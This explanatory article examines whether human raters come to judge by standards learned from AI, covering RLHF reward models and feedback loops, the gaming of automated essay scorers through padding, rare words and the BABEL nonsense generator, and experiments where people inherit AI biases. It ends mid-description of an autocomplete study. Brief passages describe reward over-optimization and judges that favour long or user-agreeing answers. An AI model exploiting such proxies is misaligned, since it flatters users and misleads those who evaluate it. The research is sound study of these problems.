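# How human raters come to judge by standards set by AI

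## What it means for a rater's standard to depend on earlier models

In AI development, a rater is a person who judges text by scoring it, labelling it or picking the better of two answers. Companies that build chatbots buy these judgements in large numbers, both to train new models and to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. Raters read a lot of AI-generated text, since that is mostly what they grade, and many also see it outside work. If this reading changes what they count as a good answer, the standard they apply to the next model comes partly from earlier models.

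### What raters do

In the most common rating task, a person sees a prompt and two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version September 2026) describes scales with five and eight points, and notes that developers usually reduce each rating to a winner and a loser before training on it. The record of which answer won is called a preference label. Some raters instead score a single answer from 1 to 5 or press a thumbs-up button. Ordinary users also rate answers. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked which they liked, and the public website Chatbot Arena (now just Arena) collects votes on pairs of answers from unnamed models.

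Other raters label data, for instance by marking whether a message is abusive. Still others write reference answers, which developers treat as correct or ideal and use as examples for models to imitate or as a grading key.

According to Lambert, models now write most of the example answers for early chat training, because they do it better at scale than most human writers. A human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent, and academic studies find that the model labels work about as well. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though. Outsiders don't know how much human and model data the laboratories use, so they can't say exactly how much human taste shapes the newest models.

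### How preference labels become a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns preference labels into a training signal. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it with the help of 40 hired contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked answers that the models had produced for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much the contractors would like the answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, which involved no human labelling, the language model generated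 answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

A reward model of this kind rests on an assumption about how people choose. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets it out,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

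where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters. This has a consequence for changing standards. A rater who becomes stricter about both answers alike still picks the same winner, and the label stays the same. A rater who comes to like bulleted lists picks different winners.

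As a made-up example, suppose that raters, given two answers of equal substance, pick the one with a list 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model must score the answer with the list higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training then pushes the model towards higher scores, not towards the 60–40 split, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty has strength b, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.405/b). With b = 0.1, a model that began by using lists half the time ends up using them about 98% of the time (odds of about 58 to 1). Developers can strengthen the penalty or correct for the feature directly, but this mechanism is one reason why a model can express a taste more strongly than the people who supplied it. Lambert calls the general problem over-optimization, in which training can go too far in maximizing a reward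 that is only a proxy for what people want.

Some newer methods don't use a reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, so raters' taste still influences the chatbot. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train on the result of the check, and raters' taste matters less. Lambert describes preference training as mostly about style. If raters' standards do come from earlier models, tone, length and layout are the first places to look for that influence.

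### The feedback loop

A model might tend to use bold headings and end with a summary. People read its output in chats, emails and reports, and raters see an especially large amount of it because developers keep giving them answers from the current model family. Lambert explains that preference labels seem to work best when the answers come from the same family as the model in training, since each family has its own patterns. After some months, the raters may come to expect the headings and mark down answers that lack them. The reward model then learns this preference, and the next model produces more headings, which the same raters and everyone else go on to read.

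This feedback loop can also occur without training a model on raters' votes. If a company uses the votes to choose between two finished models, and the votes favour headings, people will be reading answers from the model that uses headings next year.

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe the same circle for recommender systems, the software that suggests videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, and the retrained system shapes later choices. They argue that researchers need three records from every turn of the circle to observe all of it: what the system showed people, how they reacted, and how the company retrained on those reactions. Existing data rarely include all three. The retraining record is especially hard to get for chatbots. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all their human preference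 data and the methods used to collect it.

The evidence therefore covers each link in the loop separately. Preference labels certainly shape models, since that is the purpose of RLHF. It is much less settled whether reading a model's output shifts a rater's judgement, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences among the field's open questions. Practitioners do know that labels change over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes "annotator drift" in its table of common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy. A calibration task compares a rater's verdict with an agreed one. If people with the same reading habits as the rater agreed on that verdict recently, the rater and the answer key can drift together without the check detecting it.

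### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of the subject tend to confuse three claims: that people prefer AI text, that seeing AI output while judging influences their judgement, and that exposure to AI permanently changes their standard.

A blind comparison can settle whether people prefer AI text. Readers choose between a human text and an AI text written for the same purpose. They aren't told which is which, so their opinion of AI doesn't affect the result. If they prefer the AI text, the result doesn't show where their taste came from, because someone who had never seen a chatbot might have chosen the same way.

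Testing whether AI output on the screen causes raters to judge differently requires random assignment. Randomly chosen raters see a model's suggested label, score or draft while they work, and the others judge the same items without it. A difference between the two groups' judgements is in-task influence. One familiar form is anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards a value or answer they saw first.

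There are good reasons to expect AI used during a rating task to influence the rater's judgment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing the interface and training the raters altered the preferences they expressed, while the underlying reward stayed fixed. Those raters compared courses of action in a task, so the result applies to judgments of prose only by analogy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In its analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A suggested answer shown beside the question is a strong cue. Developers may also deliberately make judging with AI more common.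 Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), would use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems because human overseers alone could not keep up.

An AI suggestion shown during a task may influence a rater only while it is visible. To show that exposure changes a person's standard, an experimenter has to take the AI away, test again, and look for a remaining effect, called carry-over. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Chatbot Arena voters rejected unchanged models more often as time went on, but the vote log doesn't record which other AI systems each voter had used. They propose an experiment that would fill that gap by exposing people to stronger or weaker AI on matched tasks, having everyone rate the same saved pairs of answers, and repeating the rating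 after a delay to see how long any effect lasts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which discusses a related hypothesis about raters' state during long annotation work, points out that in observational data the mix of tasks can also change while exposure builds up, so a causal claim has to separate the two.

A group of raters can start to lean a new way on average even when each member is inconsistent. The experiment is therefore still possible if people make up their preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue, because the test compares averages over many judgements. If they are right, though, a rater making a single judgement may have no standard for AI to change.

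The kind of change the experiment looks for also matters. Psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory holds that people judge a thing against a reference that pools their past experience. On that account, a rater used to strong models finds a weaker answer disappointing while still caring about the same properties. The rater's absolute verdict (is this good enough?) gets harsher, but the relative verdict (which is better?) can stay the same. A rater who has adopted a model's style has instead gained a criterion, a property that now counts for or against an answer. That would affect relative verdicts when the two answers differ in the property. Chen and colleagues would have raters make a forced choice and also say whether each answer is acceptable, which would help distinguish the two changes.

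### Why agreement between raters and models proves little

Raters' preference for chatbot answers doesn't show that chatbots shaped their taste, because developers train chatbots to write answers that raters like. Ouyang and colleagues built a reward model to predict which answers their contractors would prefer, then trained InstructGPT against it. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Training had moved the model towards the raters, before ChatGPT existed. The same agreement today would be equally consistent with that explanation and with people having absorbed the model's habits.

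When human and model judges share a bias, its origin is equally unclear. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects research showing that preference models and automatic judges favour longer answers, that assertive answers seem more factual than they are, and that answers agreeing with the user do well. Human and model judges share several of these biases. People may have learned some of them from models, but the simpler explanation is that models learned them from people's labels. A common cause is also possible, such as a company guideline that raters should reward well-structured answers.

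Timing can help separate these explanations, which is why the rise of "delve" in human writing and speech after ChatGPT's release gets so much attention. Comparing people who differ only in their exposure to AI gives stronger evidence.

### A small model of the loop

A little arithmetic shows what has to be true for the loop to run away. Let w be the weight that raters put on some style feature, say bulleted lists. The models trained on their judgements express the feature at a times w. Raters read the output and move a fraction L of the way from their own weight towards the models' level. The new weight is

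w + L(aw − w) = w × [1 + L(a − 1)],

so each generation of models multiplies w by 1 + L(a − 1). With L = 0.1 and a = 1.5 the factor is 1.05, and after ten generations the weight has grown to about 1.63 times its starting value. The values are invented, as are all those in the table.

| L (how far raters move) | a (how strongly models express the taste) | Factor per generation | Weight after ten generations |
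|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.63 times the start |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 4.05 times the start |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 times the start |

Raters' taste for a feature grows only if the models overdo it and the raters copy the models. If a = 1, the models match the raters' taste exactly, so copying them changes nothing. If L = 0, the models can overdo the feature by half in every generation without changing the raters' taste, so a chatbot's irritating excess of lists doesn't prove that there is a loop. If developers hold the feature below what raters ask for, raters who copy the models gradually lose their taste for it. This mathematical model is crude. It puts no ceiling on w, gives everyone the same taste, and leaves out the human writing that raters also read and the possibility that they get sick of lists.

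*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out a fuller version. In each round, a model generates candidates, simulated users pick the ones closest to their current preference, the model retrains on the picks, and the preference moves a fraction β towards the average features of the new output. Here β plays the same role as L. When the training data consist only of picked outputs, the system can lock in, meaning that an item with a big enough head start in both the model's output and the users' preference takes over completely. The paper proves that if every round includes a large enough share of fixed reference data, the system settles at the same balance point wherever it starts.

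They also ran the process on an image generator with ten classes of picture. When the simulated users started with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane images rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even. The aeroplane run is weaker evidence of changing taste than it looks, because the users wanted aeroplanes from the start. With β at 0.01, their original preference still made up about 82% of the final one after twenty rounds, and nearly all the change was in the model. Wei and colleagues report that varying β mainly changed how fast the preference drifted and did not affect the lock-in, so a model's output can narrow dramatically while its users' preferences hardly change.

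That study had no human raters, and its β and the values of L in the table were both chosen freely. Real values have to come from evidence about people and models. Experiments that remove the AI and test people again provide evidence about L, while comparing what raters reward with what the resulting models produce provides evidence about a.

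## Automated essay scoring and how writers and graders adapted to it

Software has scored student essays since the 1960s, so essay scoring offers the longest record of people writing for a machine. Over that time, students may have changed how they write, and teachers how they teach, to suit the software. Human graders may also have started to reward what it rewards. Only the first effect has been documented, mostly in accounts from teachers and testing researchers, with few measurements.

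### How the software scores an essay

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, he called the qualities readers care about "trins", from "intrinsic", and the countable stand-ins for them "proxes", from "approximation". A computer of the time couldn't judge a trin such as apt word choice, but it could count how many of a student's words were missing from a list of common ones.

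For the first trial, at least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by American school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program computed 30 proxes for each. Page then used multiple regression to find the weights that made the combined proxes best match the teachers' grades. Average word length correlated with the grades at 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match, and essay length correlated at 0.32. Essay length got the largest weight in the combined formula, whose predictions correlated with the grades at 0.71.

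Page also fitted the formula on 138 essays and tested it on 138 others by different students. When he compared the grades given by four teachers and the computer, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.44 to 0.61. He headed the table "Which One is the Computer?" and argued that for practical purposes nobody could tell which set of grades was the computer's. Yet the program largely ignored word order, so a scrambled essay would have received much the same grade as the original.

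The preference for length came from people. Education Week (1995) reported on a revival of Page's project that used 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam, and noted that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. A program fitted to those scores learns the same tendency, much as a reward model learns from preference labels. Longer chatbot answers also tend to get more votes.

E-rater, the scoring engine of the American testing company Educational Testing Service (ETS), works on the same principle with better features. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) explain in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* that it measures features such as grammar errors, sentence variety, word length and the rarity of the vocabulary, then combines them in a linear regression to predict a score. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT and one of the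 best-known critics of machine scoring, adds in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that its measures of development and organization were essentially the number of sections in an essay and their average length.

Newer systems can use a large language model instead. Given an essay and marking instructions, the model can write comments, assign a score or pick the better of two essays. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, but there is no list of weights that shows the criteria, as there was in Page's system.

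### How a worse essay can win

Suppose a program scores essays from 1 to 6 with this made-up formula:

score = 1 + (number of words ÷ 200) + 0.2 × (rare words per 100 words).

Fitting a formula to ordinary exam essays could easily produce weights like these. Students who write well also tend to write more under time pressure and to know more unusual words, so the formula can predict teachers' grades fairly well without measuring anything about the argument. The table applies the formula to four invented essays.

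| Essay | Words | Rare words per 100 | Program's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear argument with evidence | 300 | 3 | 3.1 | 5 |
| A with 200 words of repetition added | 500 | 3 | 4.1 | 4 |
| A with 15 plain words swapped for rare ones | 300 | 8 | 4.1 | 4 |
| B: one claim repeated in inflated language | 600 | 8 | 5.6 | 2 |

The program scores essay B 2.5 points higher than essay A, although the teacher scores it three points lower. The two middle rows are closer to what a coached student might do. Each change takes little skill and raises the program's score by a full point while making the essay worse. The formula was accurate because length and vocabulary correlated with good writing, and that stops being true once students aim for them directly.

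Real scorers are harder to manipulate than this one. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score didn't change for 80 to 90% of the essays, whereas replacing the same share of words in the table raises the score by a full point. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

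### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS had already given its engine a tougher test in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), which invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. On these essays, human readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. These figures are from *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring.

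The writers found it easier to inflate a score than to depress one. Some essays that repeated whole paragraphs got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers. E-rater scored essays with subtle transitions and frequent literary allusions too low. Powers and colleagues concluded that nobody should use e-rater without human scorers. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short follow-up chapter, reports that ETS added flags to later versions of e-rater because of the research.

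In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates went further and replaced the human writer with a program. Their BABEL generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language) turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. Given "snow" and "holidays", it produced sentences such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" They built it in four weeks, meeting weekly, and its essays got high scores from all four scoring engines they could access.

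Perelman then submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. Every essay scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Since BABEL produced only about 500 words at a time, he made longer essays by shuffling together paragraphs from two texts on the same keywords. Of the 16 top-scoring essays, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. That fits his view that e-rater gives longer essays higher scores, though he didn't run a test that varied only length.

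Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version scored them somewhat lower, but still far too high. The researchers then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to separate BABEL essays from students' work, and it classified all 41,260 test essays correctly.

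The scorer adds the features up, so more rare words mean a higher score. The classifier could easily expose the fraud using the same features because it detects values that students don't produce, and the BABEL essays' vocabulary values didn't overlap at all with those of real essays. The classifier flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to the results table (the abstract gives 76, which is the table's figure for one of the five exam tasks). Human graders had given all but one of the flagged essays a 1 or marked them unscorable.

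Perelman calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorize rare words and pad paragraphs, and he argues that the detector would almost certainly miss that. Cahill and colleagues themselves say that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable text may be harder to identify. The detector's perfect record on BABEL essays is therefore little evidence that it would catch essays by coached students.

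### The defence that machines agree with graders

Defenders of the software point out that human graders disagree with each other too. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow report average agreement of about 92%, both between two human readers and between a human reader and e-rater. Texas makes a similar case for the engine that scores its school tests. According to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), the engine's rate of exact agreement with human scorers on spring 2023 answers was statistically equal to or higher than the human scorers' rate with each other.

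Language-model scoring gets the same defence. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could 'revolutionise' assessment* covers a trial by the British company No More Marking, in which teachers compared pairs of texts by pupils aged 11 and 12. The company's AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In the company's most recent human-judged assessment of that age group, the judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. The AI and the teachers disagreed mostly about texts of similar quality, where a mistake does less harm. However, the company was testing its own product.

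Perelman replies in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that matching human scores isn't enough to show that a program measures writing ability. The ETS experiment of 2001 supports him, because when writers set out to fool e-rater, its scores agreed with the human readers' scores much less often than the readers' scores agreed with each other.

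Agreement within one point is also a lenient standard. If human graders give 90% of essays a 3, 4 or 5, a program that gives every essay a 4 comes within a point of their scores 90% of the time. Averages can hide errors that affect particular groups, too. Perelman reports that ETS researchers found e-rater gave African American test-takers lower scores on GRE essays than human graders did.

The human scores are an imperfect standard. In the British trial, some of the largest disagreements arose because handwriting had biased the teachers or they had clicked the wrong button. Agreement with human scores is a reasonable first test of an automated scorer. To find out whether the scorer will hold up once students learn what it rewards, developers also need essays by people trying to exploit it.

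### Where school systems use it

Texas has one of the largest official automated scoring programs. In December 2023 it introduced a hybrid system in which an engine first scores every English-language written answer on the state tests, from short responses to essays. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), at least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, who also receive unusual answers and those the engine scored with low confidence. If a person scores an answer, the human score counts. People score all the Spanish-language answers.

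The agency trains the engine on students' answers from trial questions and the scores people gave them. It requires the engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that the engine is not AI in the sense of ChatGPT. It also said it hired almost 10,000 fewer graders in 2024 than in 2023, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million.

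Some districts have challenged the scores. Dallas sent in more than 5,000 tests for human rescoring, and about a third came back with a higher score. The district chose which tests to submit, so the share of all machine scores that are too low could be different. The Texas Education Agency (2026) has since begun to rescore essays automatically when a student is within one point of the next performance level, starting with the December 2025 tests. Several Texas schools and districts also had their ratings raised after a review of test scores, but The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that the engine hadn't graded any of the answers involved.

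Australia came close to adopting machine scoring for the writing part of NAPLAN, its national school test. The national testing authority, ACARA, had been investigating the idea since 2012. According to ABC News (2020), ACARA published an evaluation in 2015 of four commercial systems, all of which used algorithms that outsiders couldn't examine. In September 2017 the Education Council, made up of the country's education ministers, agreed in principle that a computer and a person would both score every online writing test in 2018.

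Three months later the ministers decided against using the software at all. The NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018) quotes the council's statement that any change would require further research and a new decision. The union had opposed the plan, and it later honoured Perelman for helping to persuade the council. ACARA maintained that its research had shown the software to be potentially viable. It said the decision was meant to allay concerns, iTnews reported in *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*. The decision was about trust as much as accuracy, and it doesn't show that the four systems had failed their evaluation.

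### What students and teachers changed

ETS's own researchers give the clearest account of adaptation to e-rater. In a 2012 study that Perelman quotes, they found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did. They suggested, as one possible explanation, that coaching schools there had students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human grader may recognize such a passage as slightly off topic and mark it down, while e-rater gives credit for its clean grammar and structure.

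This is only partial evidence that the machine changed how students wrote. The coaching schools may have taught memorization because it helps a nervous student fill the page in a foreign language, whether a person or a machine grades the essay. The researchers suggested memorization as a possible cause of the gap in scores but didn't test it. They also didn't check whether memorized phrases turned up in the students' later writing.

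Perelman says that test-preparation companies know what e-rater rewards and coach their customers accordingly, which favours students who can pay. But on the GRE in 2020, one person and e-rater each scored the essay, and ETS averaged the two scores only if they were close. If they weren't, a second person graded the essay and ETS discarded e-rater's score. A student would therefore gain nothing from an e-rater score far above the first person's.

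Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, Texas, told the Chronicle that she lets her students know a machine will grade their state essays. She thinks she also used AI to score one of their practice essays, telling them "this is who's going to be your evaluator". The official engine is a different kind of program from a chatbot, so the practice scores may have misled the students about it. Walker otherwise discourages AI in writing and had her class draft a long research paper by hand. She prepared students for the test differently, but her own idea of good writing doesn't seem to have changed.

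The National Council of Teachers of English goes further, claiming that machine scoring compels teachers to neglect what matters most in writing. That is plausible, since teachers tend to teach what tests reward, but any high-stakes essay test creates the same pressure. Perelman himself cites a 1983 case at Brooklyn College, where students who had prepared for human graders wrote a whole batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. To isolate the effect of machine scoring, researchers would have to compare similar schools that take the same test with and without it, and look at students' writing both inside and outside the exam.

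Newer tools let students revise their work in response to software comments many times before a teacher grades it. Singapore's education ministry is trying out Markly, which comments on essays. The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* describes a class that had reached its sixth draft of a social media post in two weeks. The teacher had first marked three to five scripts so that the tool could learn his style. Its comments are therefore based on his standards, but the students may end up satisfying the tool's version of them. The ministry says teachers review, edit or reject the suggestions before students see them.

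### Whether graders changed how they grade

The evidence about human graders is much weaker. The National Council of Teachers of English asserts that machines match people only because organizers train people to score like machines, for instance by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are right. If so, the graders are following instructions and might well still mark down a false claim in their own classrooms. The council also doesn't compare graders' training before and after machine scoring arrived, so the software may not be the reason for the rule.

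The 2001 ETS study, by contrast, suggested training human scorers in the aspects of writing that e-rater does not measure, according to the council's summary. Graders who followed that advice would move away from the machine's criteria.

The British trial comes closest to showing a machine changing teachers' judgements. No More Marking went back to some of the teachers whose decisions differed most from the AI's. After learning that the AI disagreed with them about particular texts, several accepted that it was probably right and that handwriting had swayed them. But they probably never believed that neat handwriting made an argument better, so the AI may only have helped them apply a standard they already held. The company didn't report a control group or test whether the teachers judged differently afterwards.

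Texas uses human scores as the standard for checking its engine. The agency says it pauses scoring and reprograms the engine if it doesn't replicate human scores well enough. It also trains its scorers on sample answers that educators have graded and discussed. The agency doesn't state in its public description of the process whether scorers can see the engine's score before giving their own. If they can, they might move their scores towards it, which would inflate the measured agreement. Scorers also get extra borderline and unusual answers, which could shift their sense of a normal essay even if they never see the engine's score.

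Grading less may have a slower effect on teachers. New Zealand now uses AI to mark its national reading, writing and maths tests, and Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reports that the number of human check markers fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026. A paper for the secondary teachers' union argues that marking is how teachers learn and maintain standards. Teachers who mark fewer scripts may get less practice applying their own standards and rely more on those implied by the software's results. The union has an interest in keeping the work, and its paper doesn't measure this change.

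None of this shows that graders' own standards have shifted towards a machine's. Researchers have shown experts an AI's scores for videos of teaching, but testing whether an engine has a lasting effect on how teachers judge essays would require pairs like A and B in the table. If teachers randomly assigned to see the engine's scores still preferred the long, inflated essay more often than other teachers did after the scores were removed, they would have picked up the machine's criterion.

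## Laboratory tests of whether people keep an AI's bias after it is gone

Psychologists have tested whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. This kind of test is missing for essay graders, and the experiments used simpler material, such as faces, moving dots and invented medical samples. In most of them, working with a biased AI moved people's own judgements towards the AI's. The shift can last for some minutes after people stop using the AI, but whether it lasts for days is not yet known.

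### Faces judged alongside a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad, so the bias grew from 3 percentage points in the people to 15 in the network.

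The network seems to have amplified the bias because people's answers were so noisy. People had classified only 63% of the sets correctly, so the faces didn't predict their answers well, and a network trained to predict those answers was more accurate if it favoured the more common one. The researchers tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, each 53% "sad". A network trained on correct labels with a few switched to "sad" had a bias of 3 points, while one trained on random labels classified every set as sad.

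In the loop model from the first section, *a* measures how strongly models express their raters' taste, and here it would be about 5. That figure probably doesn't apply to chatbots, because this network could only answer "sad" or "happy", while a reward model can represent a slight preference as a small gap in score.

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time, which is in-task influence. Their first answers are better evidence of learning, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer to that set. The "sad" share of these first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, about three-quarters of the way from the baseline to the network's 65%.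 People had learned the bias, but they were still seeing the network's answer after every set, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have kept it.

A comparison group saw other people's answers instead, and the group's own answers hardly changed (50.6% "sad" before, 51.5% during). But those other people answered "sad" only about 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on.

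Glickman and Sharot also misled some participants about their partner. People who believed that the network's answers came from another person answered "sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block, compared with 61.4% for those who were told the truth. People who believed that human answers came from an AI answered "sad" 54.6% of the time, while human answers that were correctly labelled had no measurable effect. Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the partner was an AI contributed to the shift. A rater who thinks poorly of chatbots' prose might therefore learn less from it.

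### Moving dots and pictures of managers

In the second experiment, 120 people watched a cloud of dots and estimated what percentage of them were moving to the right. Working alone, they overestimated by 0.6 points on average. They then did 30 trials with each of several algorithms, always giving their own estimate first. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people overestimated by 2.7 points while working with it. In a follow-up, a new group worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their average bias reached 5 points and grew with practice.

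An algorithm that was always right had the opposite effect, cutting people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People seem to learn from whatever feedback they get, which is also why calibration tasks can help raters.

Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

Only the third experiment removed the AI's output before the final test. Participants looked at photographs of six people who differed in race and gender, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, each for 1.5 seconds. 85% of the pictures showed White men. When participants repeated the first task, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the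 rate fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups' changes was a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46), close to the 0.5 conventionally considered a medium effect.

The bias carried over, but the delay was very short because the final test followed the pictures in the same experiment. Glickman and Sharot replicated the result with a slightly different task. They say further research is needed to establish whether the amplified bias lasts.

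### Diagnoses after the AI is switched off

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports the clearest tests of carry-over. Participants classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative for a fictitious disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Some participants also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, that was correct for 50 of 60 samples. It was wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

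In the second experiment, everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. People who had worked with the AI got 18% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. In the third experiment, one group started with the AI and still got 33% of these samples wrong after the researchers switched it off. Starting alone did not protect the other group, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the recommendations appeared.

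People seem to have picked up a criterion from the AI. Vicente and Matute also consider that people may have stopped paying attention while the AI was helping and taken time to start again, which may account for some of the errors. But inattention should also have caused errors on the mirror-image samples, with 60% dark cells, and the same people misclassified only 1–2% of those after the AI was off. The bias also spread to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified on average 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its bias, against 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet (d = 0.61).

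In the second experiment, 58% of the participants who had used the AI said they had noticed it make mistakes, and in the third, 81% did.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, replicated the carry-over and tested whether a warning would prevent it. In their last experiment, 243 people did the task with the AI, with the AI after reading a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes, or without the AI. The table gives error rates on the kind of sample for which the AI always gave the wrong recommendation.

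| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase, all unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI in first phase | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | No AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI in first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | No AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning did little while people were using the AI. In the unaided phase, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, and the warned group didn't. Vicente and Matute take this to mean that the warning worked. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in this phase, so this experiment alone is weak support for warnings. Their previous experiment is better evidence, because warned people made significantly fewer errors overall, and got 13–14% of the critical samples wrong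 once they were on their own, compared with 24–31% for the others. Information about the AI's errors did not change how people classified the evenly balanced samples in either of the first two experiments.

Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term", but their unaided phase began straight after the assisted one, and the whole task in the 2026 study took about 13 minutes. Some evidence comes from actual work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria, but a case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

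### Opinions after writing with autocomplete

Unlike questions about tissue samples, questions of opinion have no right answers, which makes them more like judgements of style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers set up one group's assistant to argue that social media is good for society and the other's to argue that it is bad. A control group wrote unassisted.

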